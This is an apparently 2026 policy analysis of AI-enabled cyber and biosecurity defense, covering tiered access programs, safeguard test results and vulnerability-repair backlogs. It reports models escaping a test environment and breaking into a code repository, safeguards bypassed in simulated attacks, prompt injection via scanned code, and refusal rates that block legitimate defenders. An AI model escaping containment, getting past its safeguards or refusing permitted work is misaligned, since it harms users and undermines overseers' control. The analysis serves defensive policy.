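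Foreign suppliers would remain a problem. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. That would not persuade a company with few American customers to screen. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law.

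AI affects how long a screening system stays useful. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software, whose makers issued fixes before the study was published. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* sensibly concludes that somebody has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them. If a government paid only for the first certification, the protection it bought would weaken over time.

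### Monitoring outbreaks

Early detection of an outbreak benefits millions of people who would never pay for it individually, so governments have to be the main buyers. Brookings lists outbreak surveillance among the uses federal agencies should prioritize, but rules can create steadier demand than recommendations. The EU's revised Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive, which member states must write into national law by July 2027, requires health and water authorities to work together on which health threats to look for in sewage. Laboratories and software companies can then expect regular work even between epidemics.

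The slow parts of monitoring are often physical or administrative. Suppose a sewage sample waits three days for collection, spends two days in transport and three in a sequencing queue, and takes one day to analyse. Officials then need five days to decide what to do. AI that made the analysis instant would cut the total from 14 days to 13. Daily collection and a plan that officials had agreed in advance might save six days.

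American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Better software would not help them much until they knew who should take a sample, which laboratory should receive it and how soon that laboratory had to respond. A government could write deadlines for results into its contracts with laboratories and pay them for meeting those deadlines.

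## What AI companies build and whom they let use it first

Governments can only buy tools that exist, and most developers build them on base models from a few companies. Those companies decide which skills to train, which products to sell, which requests to refuse and who can use a new model first. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic changed all four during 2026, after their models became very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

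### Training, products and refusals

A company can train a model for security work. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it had directly trained to find software flaws (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In August it followed with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in finding flaws and developing exploits.

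The extra training had mixed results. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the specialised model was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. But Sol did better on a harder version of this task under the standard step limit. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. The clearest difference was that the specialised model refused far fewer requests.

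OpenAI claims a larger gain for GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November. The company wrote in its announcement that this model beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the announcement itself, adds that the training taught the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. A hospital that asks a model to test one server, for example, does not want it to attack the hospital's suppliers as well. The training included a simulation of an incident that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into a large online code repository.

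Companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or they can add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block those that look dangerous. A company can switch off the classifiers for just one customer, but removing a trained refusal usually takes more training, which is one reason OpenAI makes separate cyber models.

Both kinds of refusal can stop legitimate work, because a request to break into a server looks much the same whether or not the person asking owns the server. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its generally available models block most cyber work, though people can still use them to review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across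 the leading models. A strict refusal policy therefore delays some defenders as well as some attackers, and a company that wants to delay only attackers has to find out who its users are.

### Matching access to the model and the defender

Differential access means giving defenders better access to a model than attackers have. It can take three broad forms, with more restrictive forms for models with more dangerous abilities.

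| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The abilities carry little risk, or attackers can already get them elsewhere | Everyone, with subsidies or practical help for the most important defenders | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | The abilities carry a medium or fairly high risk | Users who pass checks, with different abilities unlocked for different users | The checks are expensive and slow down adoption |
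| Deny by default | The abilities could give an ordinary attacker the power of a state's hackers | A few closely vetted defenders or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

Even under denial by default, some defenders can use the model, whereas locking it away would exclude them all. Without that access, defenders would have no chance to prepare before an attacker stole the model or built a similar one.

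The choice of who gets access first depends partly on what the model can do, including what other people could get it to do with scaffolding or further training. It also depends on the company's goal. A company that wants to repair widely used open-source programs should start with their maintainers and with security researchers, while one worried about blackouts should start with electricity companies and their suppliers.

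The third factor is which defender would get access. An organisation has a stronger claim to early access if an attack on it would do great damage, or if its work protects many others. But it must also be able to use the model well and keep intruders out of its account, and the organisations that need help most are often the worst at this. A large cloud company can usually do both, but a town's water utility may have one technician and a shared password, and anyone who stole the password could use the model too. The utility would probably do better with a finished product, or with a security firm that uses the model on its behalf.

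Independent researchers don't run critical infrastructure, but they may find flaws in programs that millions of people use. A company could unlock exploit development for them and closely monitor how they use it. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer or a government could keep the model to itself and attack clients' systems at their request. A bank, for example, could learn where it was vulnerable without its staff using the model.

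### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started with a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals proved their identity through an automated check, and a few organisations got access through partnerships. Approved users got fewer refusals when learning about security, writing secure programs or responsibly looking for flaws.

OpenAI then expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Those in the highest tiers could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for defensive work. It refused fewer requests and could analyse a compiled program, the form that computers run, without the source code that people write. This is useful for studying malicious software, which usually comes without its source code.

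In August OpenAI reorganised access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the classifiers, for work such as reviewing code, investigating intrusions and checking repairs. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits and testing systems by attacking them.

OpenAI measured how often each arrangement answers advanced requests, such as how to get around a login or chain several flaws together.

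| Model and access | Refusals that remain | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Classifiers and trained refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Fewer trained refusals | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Very few trained refusals | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because the model had also learned to refuse them. The test did not cover ordinary defensive work, where Blue users may still notice a large improvement. It also measured only whether the model answered, not whether the answer worked.

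Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (which anyone can download) with the refusals removed. The 2 per cent figure supports this complaint where a defender needs a working exploit, for instance to prove to a sceptical manager that a flaw is dangerous. It is weak evidence of a disadvantage in finding or repairing flaws, which Blue permits.

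Applicants for either tier must verify their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that protects the account even if someone steals the password. OpenAI monitors what users do and may restrict its most permissive models for customers who do not want it to keep any data. It is especially cautious about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about who is asking and why.

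OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. It added more identity checks, account checks and monitoring, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. The first wave of 2026 relied mainly on knowing who the user was. The newer safeguards also protect against the model doing something that an honest user never asked for.

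### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic began with tight restrictions on access. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. In June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

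In that announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a publicly available version of a Mythos-class model. It blocks some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older, weaker model. An Anthropic manager said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too. Anthropic seems to have made the safeguards strong enough by giving up some precision.

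In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its other scheme for vetted security teams to form the Cyber Verification Program. Its three tiers cover the Mythos models and the more widely available Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software |
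| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its registration details, describes its security work and declares that it protects its accounts. Red Team applicants also need to show that they do this kind of work. A large testing firm might point to a recognised accreditation or to a flaw it was recently credited with finding. A smaller firm needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report.

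Red Team members must also run background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit what those devices can connect to. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it cannot do in the tier below. Existing Glasswing members moved into this top tier without a new review for the models they already used. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier.

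Anthropic keeps records to look for misuse. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for the Mythos models, and Anthropic staff can review conversations that an automated system has flagged. Customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. For other customers, retention may be a serious obstacle because the records could contain confidential code and details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the records on cloud systems they control while automated monitoring continues.

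The company tested the tiers on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, and Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each attack five times per tier. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that under Defense Access the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked nothing, and the model succeeded 34 times, or 68 per cent of the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives nearly the same success rate, 67.6 per cent, for the model with no safeguards.

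The classifiers evidently separate the tiers, but a success rate of 8 per cent still matters when a user can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one success. They would also set off about 18 blocks. A patient attacker with a Defense Access account would probably succeed eventually, but the records would give Anthropic many chances to notice before then. The test measures only how well the safeguards stop attacks. Defenders would also want to know how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate investigations, which Anthropic warns will sometimes happen.

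Since October, Anthropic has added Claude Mythos 5.2 to Defense Access. From 15 December, the programme no longer allows API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. Before that date, keys had to expire within seven days, so a thief who copied one could use it for up to a week. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program now offers biologists advanced capabilities in their field. Approval for one programme does not carry over to the other.

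### Results without the model

Most hospitals will never have a red team, and many could not secure an account with access to an unrestricted model. An AI company can give them the model's results instead. Since August, Anthropic's Enterprise customers have been able to run its code scanner, Claude Security, on Claude Mythos 5.

The customer selects a collection of code, and the scanner runs Mythos over it in the background. For each flaw, the scanner returns the type, ratings for severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. The customer never prompts Mythos directly, so anyone who wants to work on a fix in conversation has to use whichever models they already have access to. A person must approve each fix before it goes into the code.

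Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products the same way. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can talk to the model directly and steer it, which these products are designed to prevent.

Restricting exploit development makes it harder for a model to weed out false alarms. This arrangement also eases that problem, because a scanner could write an exploit in a sealed environment, use it to confirm the flaw, then delete it and return only the repair to the defender.

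Anthropic describes the risk as much lower but does not quantify it, and users can get around the restriction. A flaw report shows where to attack, and a suggested fix makes this clearer. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but a criminal could copy an open-source program into their own account, scan it, keep the results secret and ask an open-weight model to write the exploit. Somebody might also hide instructions to the model in the code it is scanning. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model on task.

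A fair test would give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and either the scanner, direct access to the model behind it, or only an open-weight model. If those with the scanner produced hardly any more working exploits than those with the open-weight model, Anthropic's confidence in the design would be justified.

AI companies can also provide a model's results through other firms. Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm may run a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and give clients only work they have reviewed, or sell a constrained product, which, like the scanner, lets customers use the model only for a fixed task. Each service or product needs its own approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. Managed services suit the town water utility well, but the number of reviewers limits how many clients a firm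 can serve.

### How long a head start lasts

A head start begins when a defender can use a model and ends when attackers can use a comparable one. Rivals, thieves and people who get around the safeguards on public models can all end it.

Open-weight models set one fairly clear limit on how long restricting access can keep a capability from attackers, because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, attackers would have gained access to a comparable model sometime between early August and early November.

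The table adds these dates to the earlier worked example. It assumes that attackers need three months to build and deploy a tool and that defenders need six, after help with data, funding and purchasing.

| Defenders | Access from | Head start | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners | 7 April | 4 to 7 months | +1 to +4 months |
| Second Glasswing group | 2 June | 2 to 5 months | −1 to +2 months |
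| New members of the October programme | 6 October | −2 to +1 months | −5 to −2 months |

In this example, the launch partners get a useful lead, but the October members are too late at either end of the estimate. All members of the June group had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start, so many probably had less time than the table shows. Some partners had a little more because they had used the model for several weeks before the April announcement.

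Open-weight developers may have needed longer to match Mythos Preview than the usual gap implies, since Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic forecast a longer gap than AISI did. In June it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after the April launch. In the worked example, the low end of that range, eight months, would give the launch partners a five-month lead, but the October members would still be a month late.

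OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, took less time to catch up. AISI's tests had already shown that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, was far ahead of the earlier trend, and by 9 June OpenAI was giving vetted defenders a version of it with fewer guardrails. Anthropic was therefore the only company offering defenders this level of ability for about two months at most. A rival's restricted release gives attackers another company to steal from and another set of safeguards to get around, though it does not help them immediately.

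When a public model is about as capable as a restricted one, defenders' head start depends mainly on the public model's safeguards. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can, are the same underlying model. On Anthropic's simulated attacks, the publicly available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards removed, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. An attacker who found a reliable way around Opus 5.5's safeguards would therefore have an assistant at least as capable as the one defenders have in Mythos 5.1. The head start from a restricted release can thus end suddenly, even if no rival trains a new model.

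Each new model also gives defenders another, smaller head start. The October members got Mythos 5.1, which had come out in September. If open-weight models take four to seven months to match it, that head start will last until early 2027. It helps only with flaws that older models could not find or exploit, but those may well be the ones defenders have not yet fixed. Repeated early access could keep defenders slightly ahead for years if companies keep offering it and defenders finish each round of repairs before the next begins.

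### Who should choose the recipients

In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about how many defenders should benefit. Anthropic kept Mythos within a controlled group and argued for caution. OpenAI opened its scheme to vetted officials at every level of American government. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company did not believe it should decide alone who gets its tools. She wanted help to reach more than "the Fortune 50", Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*.

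Giving more organisations access makes a break-in more likely. If each organisation has a one in a thousand chance per month of letting an attacker into its account, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 18 per cent with 200 organisations and 86 per cent with 2,000. But a company can close a stolen account once it notices, and 1,800 more organisations can repair their systems in the meantime. Wide access looks better if break-ins are quick to detect and the account gives limited capabilities, which is true of a scanner and much less true of an unrestricted exploit-writing model.

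By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the same basic arrangement, with a large tier for defensive work and a smaller one for attacking systems with permission. Anthropic has said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers at first. The companies still differ on how strict the checks are and how much the ordinary tier unlocks, though these differences are harder to see in their announcements.

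Small organisations find it harder to pass those checks. Anthropic's Red Team tier excludes individuals, and a company's own testers need evidence of a proper security programme, such as a current certificate from an outside auditor or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year. Requiring this evidence is reasonable protection against a criminal with a newly registered company, but an honest start-up may have none of it. A regional security association could help by vouching for small members it knows and taking responsibility for checking on them afterwards.

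The choice of recipients also affects competition. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners. Their share prices had fallen in March, when investors learned about Mythos and feared it would reduce demand for existing security products. Companies with early access could build the new model into their products before smaller competitors had tried it. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and pointed out that selective access also helps AI companies make money. An AI company may have a commercial interest in favouring large customers even if it has good safety reasons for every choice it makes.

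Defenders outside the United States depend on an American company's decision, and sometimes on the American government's. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, which Anthropic would not name. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats the Financial Times' list of 14, all rich countries except India. None is in Africa or Latin America, where hospitals and banks run much of the same software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites reports that NATO and the EU's ENISA also got access. Foreign users benefit if an American partner fixes software they also use, but nobody may be checking software that only their own country uses.

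That summer the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the government allowed Mythos 5 back, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. A power company outside the US could have lost the model partway through repairing its systems, without having done anything wrong. This is another reason to use more than one supplier. Governments could also keep an open-weight model to run themselves, even if it is several months behind.

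The government's other powers are mostly informal. An executive order of 2 June asks AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. Officials also help review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, according to CNA. They know more than a company does about hostile states and which systems the country can't do without. But the government also has its own hackers, who have reasons to want some flaws left unfixed, and it was in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract while helping the company choose its users.

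When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run such large security projects. That body could also publish criteria for early access, reserve places for small organisations and foreign applicants, and hear appeals. At present, an organisation that Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application, and it may withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

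An independent body would need the companies' test results before a model's release. It would also need enough staff to vet applicants in days, because a three-month review would use up most of a four-month head start. It could avoid much of that delay by approving defenders in advance, so that a water utility, for example, could start work on the day the next model was ready.

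## What happened when defenders got powerful cyber models first

By November 2026, vetted defenders had been using Claude Mythos Preview for seven months and OpenAI's less restricted models for about as long. Cybersecurity is therefore the fullest test so far of whether a protective use of AI can get ahead of a dangerous one. The number of flaws the models found is a poor measure of success, because a hospital becomes safer only after someone has confirmed a flaw, reported it to the software's maintainers, written a fix and installed it on the hospital's machines.

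### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

The most detailed public record is the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table gives the totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
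| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 without an outside check |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |
| Repair installed by users | Unknown |

The outside firms had checked only one in six suspected flaws. Even if they did all of that work after April, they checked about 900 a month, and at that pace the other 31,590 would take almost three years. The list is also growing quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 on 8 October, so the models may have added almost 9,000 in the next 25 days.

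The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they checked, which suggests that the models rarely reported flaws that did not exist. The figure does not measure how many findings were useful, because it includes flaws that people had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

Repair is slower still. Maintainers had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by Tuskira, a security company, which found that Anthropic sent maintainers about 25 reports a day over roughly the first nine weeks, while they fixed about 1.5 flaws a day. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the 22 May totals of 1,596 reports and 97 repairs. Between then and 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day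 and fixed about 3. Their pace had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a repair tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 repairs out of 530 that maintainers had finished. The difficult ones were still open, so the real average is probably much longer.

Nobody seems to have counted how many users have installed the fixes. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report to a maintainer and a working fix inside a large company, which has to test the new version before relying on it. Delays are worse where computers control physical equipment. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 industrial organisations in which only 15 per cent installed fixes at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff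 or expertise, and about as many worried about stopping their equipment.

### How far to trust the totals

Anthropic announced in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It gave only totals for the partners, because publishing details before users had installed fixes would have helped attackers. The open-source results allow a rough check of that total. Reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for 1,094 (62 per cent). If the same share applied to the partners' results, the 10,000 would fall to about 6,200.

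In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. Garrity works for VulnCheck, but anyone can repeat the comparison using Anthropic's published ledger of individual findings.

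The ledger and the dashboard disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

| 2026 | Suspected flaws | Fixed, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | 23,019 | 97 | 27 |
| September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck's conclusion that repairs have stalled depends on the ledger, which gained only 15 repairs between September and November, while the dashboard gained 208. Delays in updating the ledger probably explain part of the gap, because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, and it had updated the ledger only twice by September. The dashboard is therefore likely to be more accurate, but Anthropic compiles both, so neither count is independent.

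According to Poireault, 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates, and Anthropic has withdrawn another 419. Together these make up 28 per cent of the ledger.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained more strongly that the company was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had been fixed. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's tests leave that question open, since they showed a clear jump in exploit development but not in discovery.

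Other companies' results are even harder to check. In two months, an automated system built by Palo Alto Networks found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Only 8 per cent were kinds that fuzzing usually catches. Most never crash a program, such as a flaw that lets a logged-in user open somebody else's files. Outsiders cannot check the total because the company did not name any of the projects.

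OpenAI does not appear to have published a running count of repairs. The closest figure comes from the first week of Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI launched in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. Tech Trenches' *Why AI Security Tools Still Need Your Engineers* reports that the two companies examined 19 open-source projects that week and proposed 64 changes to their code. Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding before it reached a maintainer. This avoids wasting maintainers' time, but the approach can grow only as fast as a security firm can hire.

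### The load on maintainers

Maintainers' own records, which are independent of Anthropic's, show a similar imbalance. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, they explain that just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year led to 43 published flaws. The other nine in ten took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to prove that code is not exploitable than to show that it is.

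If an engineer needs four hours to assess each report, nine reports a month take 36 hours and 70 take 280. At 70 a month, the project would need almost two full-time engineers just to assess the reports.

AI security reports have become much better. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), an OpenSSL engineer said that AI reports were "appalling" 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. Another drawback of suppressing exploit development in defenders' models is therefore that it makes their reports slower to verify.

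Good reports can still overwhelm a small team. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said in May that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design fixes. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* policy, Anthropic is to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

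### Where repair kept up

Organisations fixed flaws much faster when they found them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual. In June, Microsoft published fixes for 208 flaws in one day, its largest monthly release since at least 2017.

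Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with the 1.5 a day that open-source maintainers were fixing from Anthropic's reports at about the same time. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through a formal reporting process. The comparison is loose, because the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix and many more engineers were working on them. But Anthropic's models searched for the flaws in both cases, so the difference in pace came mostly from what happened after the flaws were found.

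Large companies have backlogs too. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) reports a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery in which three-quarters of security teams said their backlog of unresolved findings had grown over the past year. Among teams that closed findings without fully checking them, 57 per cent said at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real. Half of all respondents said hiring more people would not solve the problem.

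### Attempts to speed up confirmation and repair

On 8 October Anthropic said that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." That day it launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's findings to open-source projects without human review. This removes Anthropic's review queue by leaving the maintainers to check the findings.

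The work of checking reports varies by project. Professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 worth disclosing. Another 11 were real but duplicated known flaws, and one was wrong. The curl project rejected more than half of the reports it examined and confirmed six others as low-severity flaws. Earlier checks had probably left few serious flaws in curl, and its maintainers know better than an outside tester which behaviour is intentional.

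Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The advice is sensible, but it leaves out the projects that most need help.

Companies are also trying to automate the checking. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which one group of AI agents looks for flaws and another tries to disprove each finding. Cloudflare recommends using a different model for the second job, because a single model tends to look at the code the same way each time. OpenAI is building what it calls a Defense Factory to find, confirm and repair flaws continuously. Automated repair still needs careful checking, because experts who examined AI-written patches after the AI Cyber Challenge found that a fair share were wrong despite passing every test.

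Better coordination could remove some of the duplicate work Torvalds described. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearing house for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Technology and finance companies announced at least five joint projects between May and July, including Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, and the Linux Foundation's Akrites. A clearing house could tell people who report a known flaw that a repair is already under way. However, its list of unrepaired flaws would also make it a target for attackers.

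Defenders can sometimes block access to many flaws at once instead of repairing them one at a time. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic had Claude search 25 projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, let anyone reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was switched off. Its maintainers closed that path. That one change protects users against every flaw in those lines, including any that nobody has found.

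### Engineers for power and water companies

A better scanner does little for a water company with no engineer to read the results. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that critical infrastructure providers find repairs especially hard, and that it was unclear how much organisations with few resources would benefit.

On 27 August, more than 100 technology and security companies warned in an open letter that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand better security from its suppliers. They also asked leading AI companies to give defenders responsible access and help them use it, especially those who run critical infrastructure. The advice may still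 be right, but many of the signatories sell security products or AI models and would profit if people followed it.

A week later OpenAI announced its pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the first participants will be public-sector and water-system defenders, and that the pilot will expand once the partners have developed a repeatable approach.

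Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program works through utilities' existing suppliers, such as Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment. Anthropic gives these companies engineers, access to its models and its threat research, which they use to repair their customers' systems. The company admits that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). Anthropic plans to start with a small group and learn what works.

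Working through existing suppliers is a good idea because a company that looks after 500 small utilities can test a repair once and install it at all of them. But *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) points out that nobody has explained how the partners will test repairs without interrupting a utility's service, or who will pay for the computing.

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. After changing their defences, the operators of a real plant could run the same attack on a replica to see whether the change worked. The experiment did not measure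 how fast anyone could repair a plant. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published results from its infrastructure programme.

### Whether more searching favours attackers or defenders

Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the general question of who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, extra investment helps attackers when both sides are investing little and defenders when both are investing a lot. Cheap AI has much the same effect as a large increase in investment by both sides.

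A simplified model shows why this happens with software. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance *f* of finding any one of them. Defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it and defenders have not repaired it, which has a probability of *f* × (1 − *r* × *f*). If the two sides search independently, the chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is

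*1 − [1 − f × (1 − r × f)]¹⁰*

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair 90% | Defenders repair 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | Over 99% |

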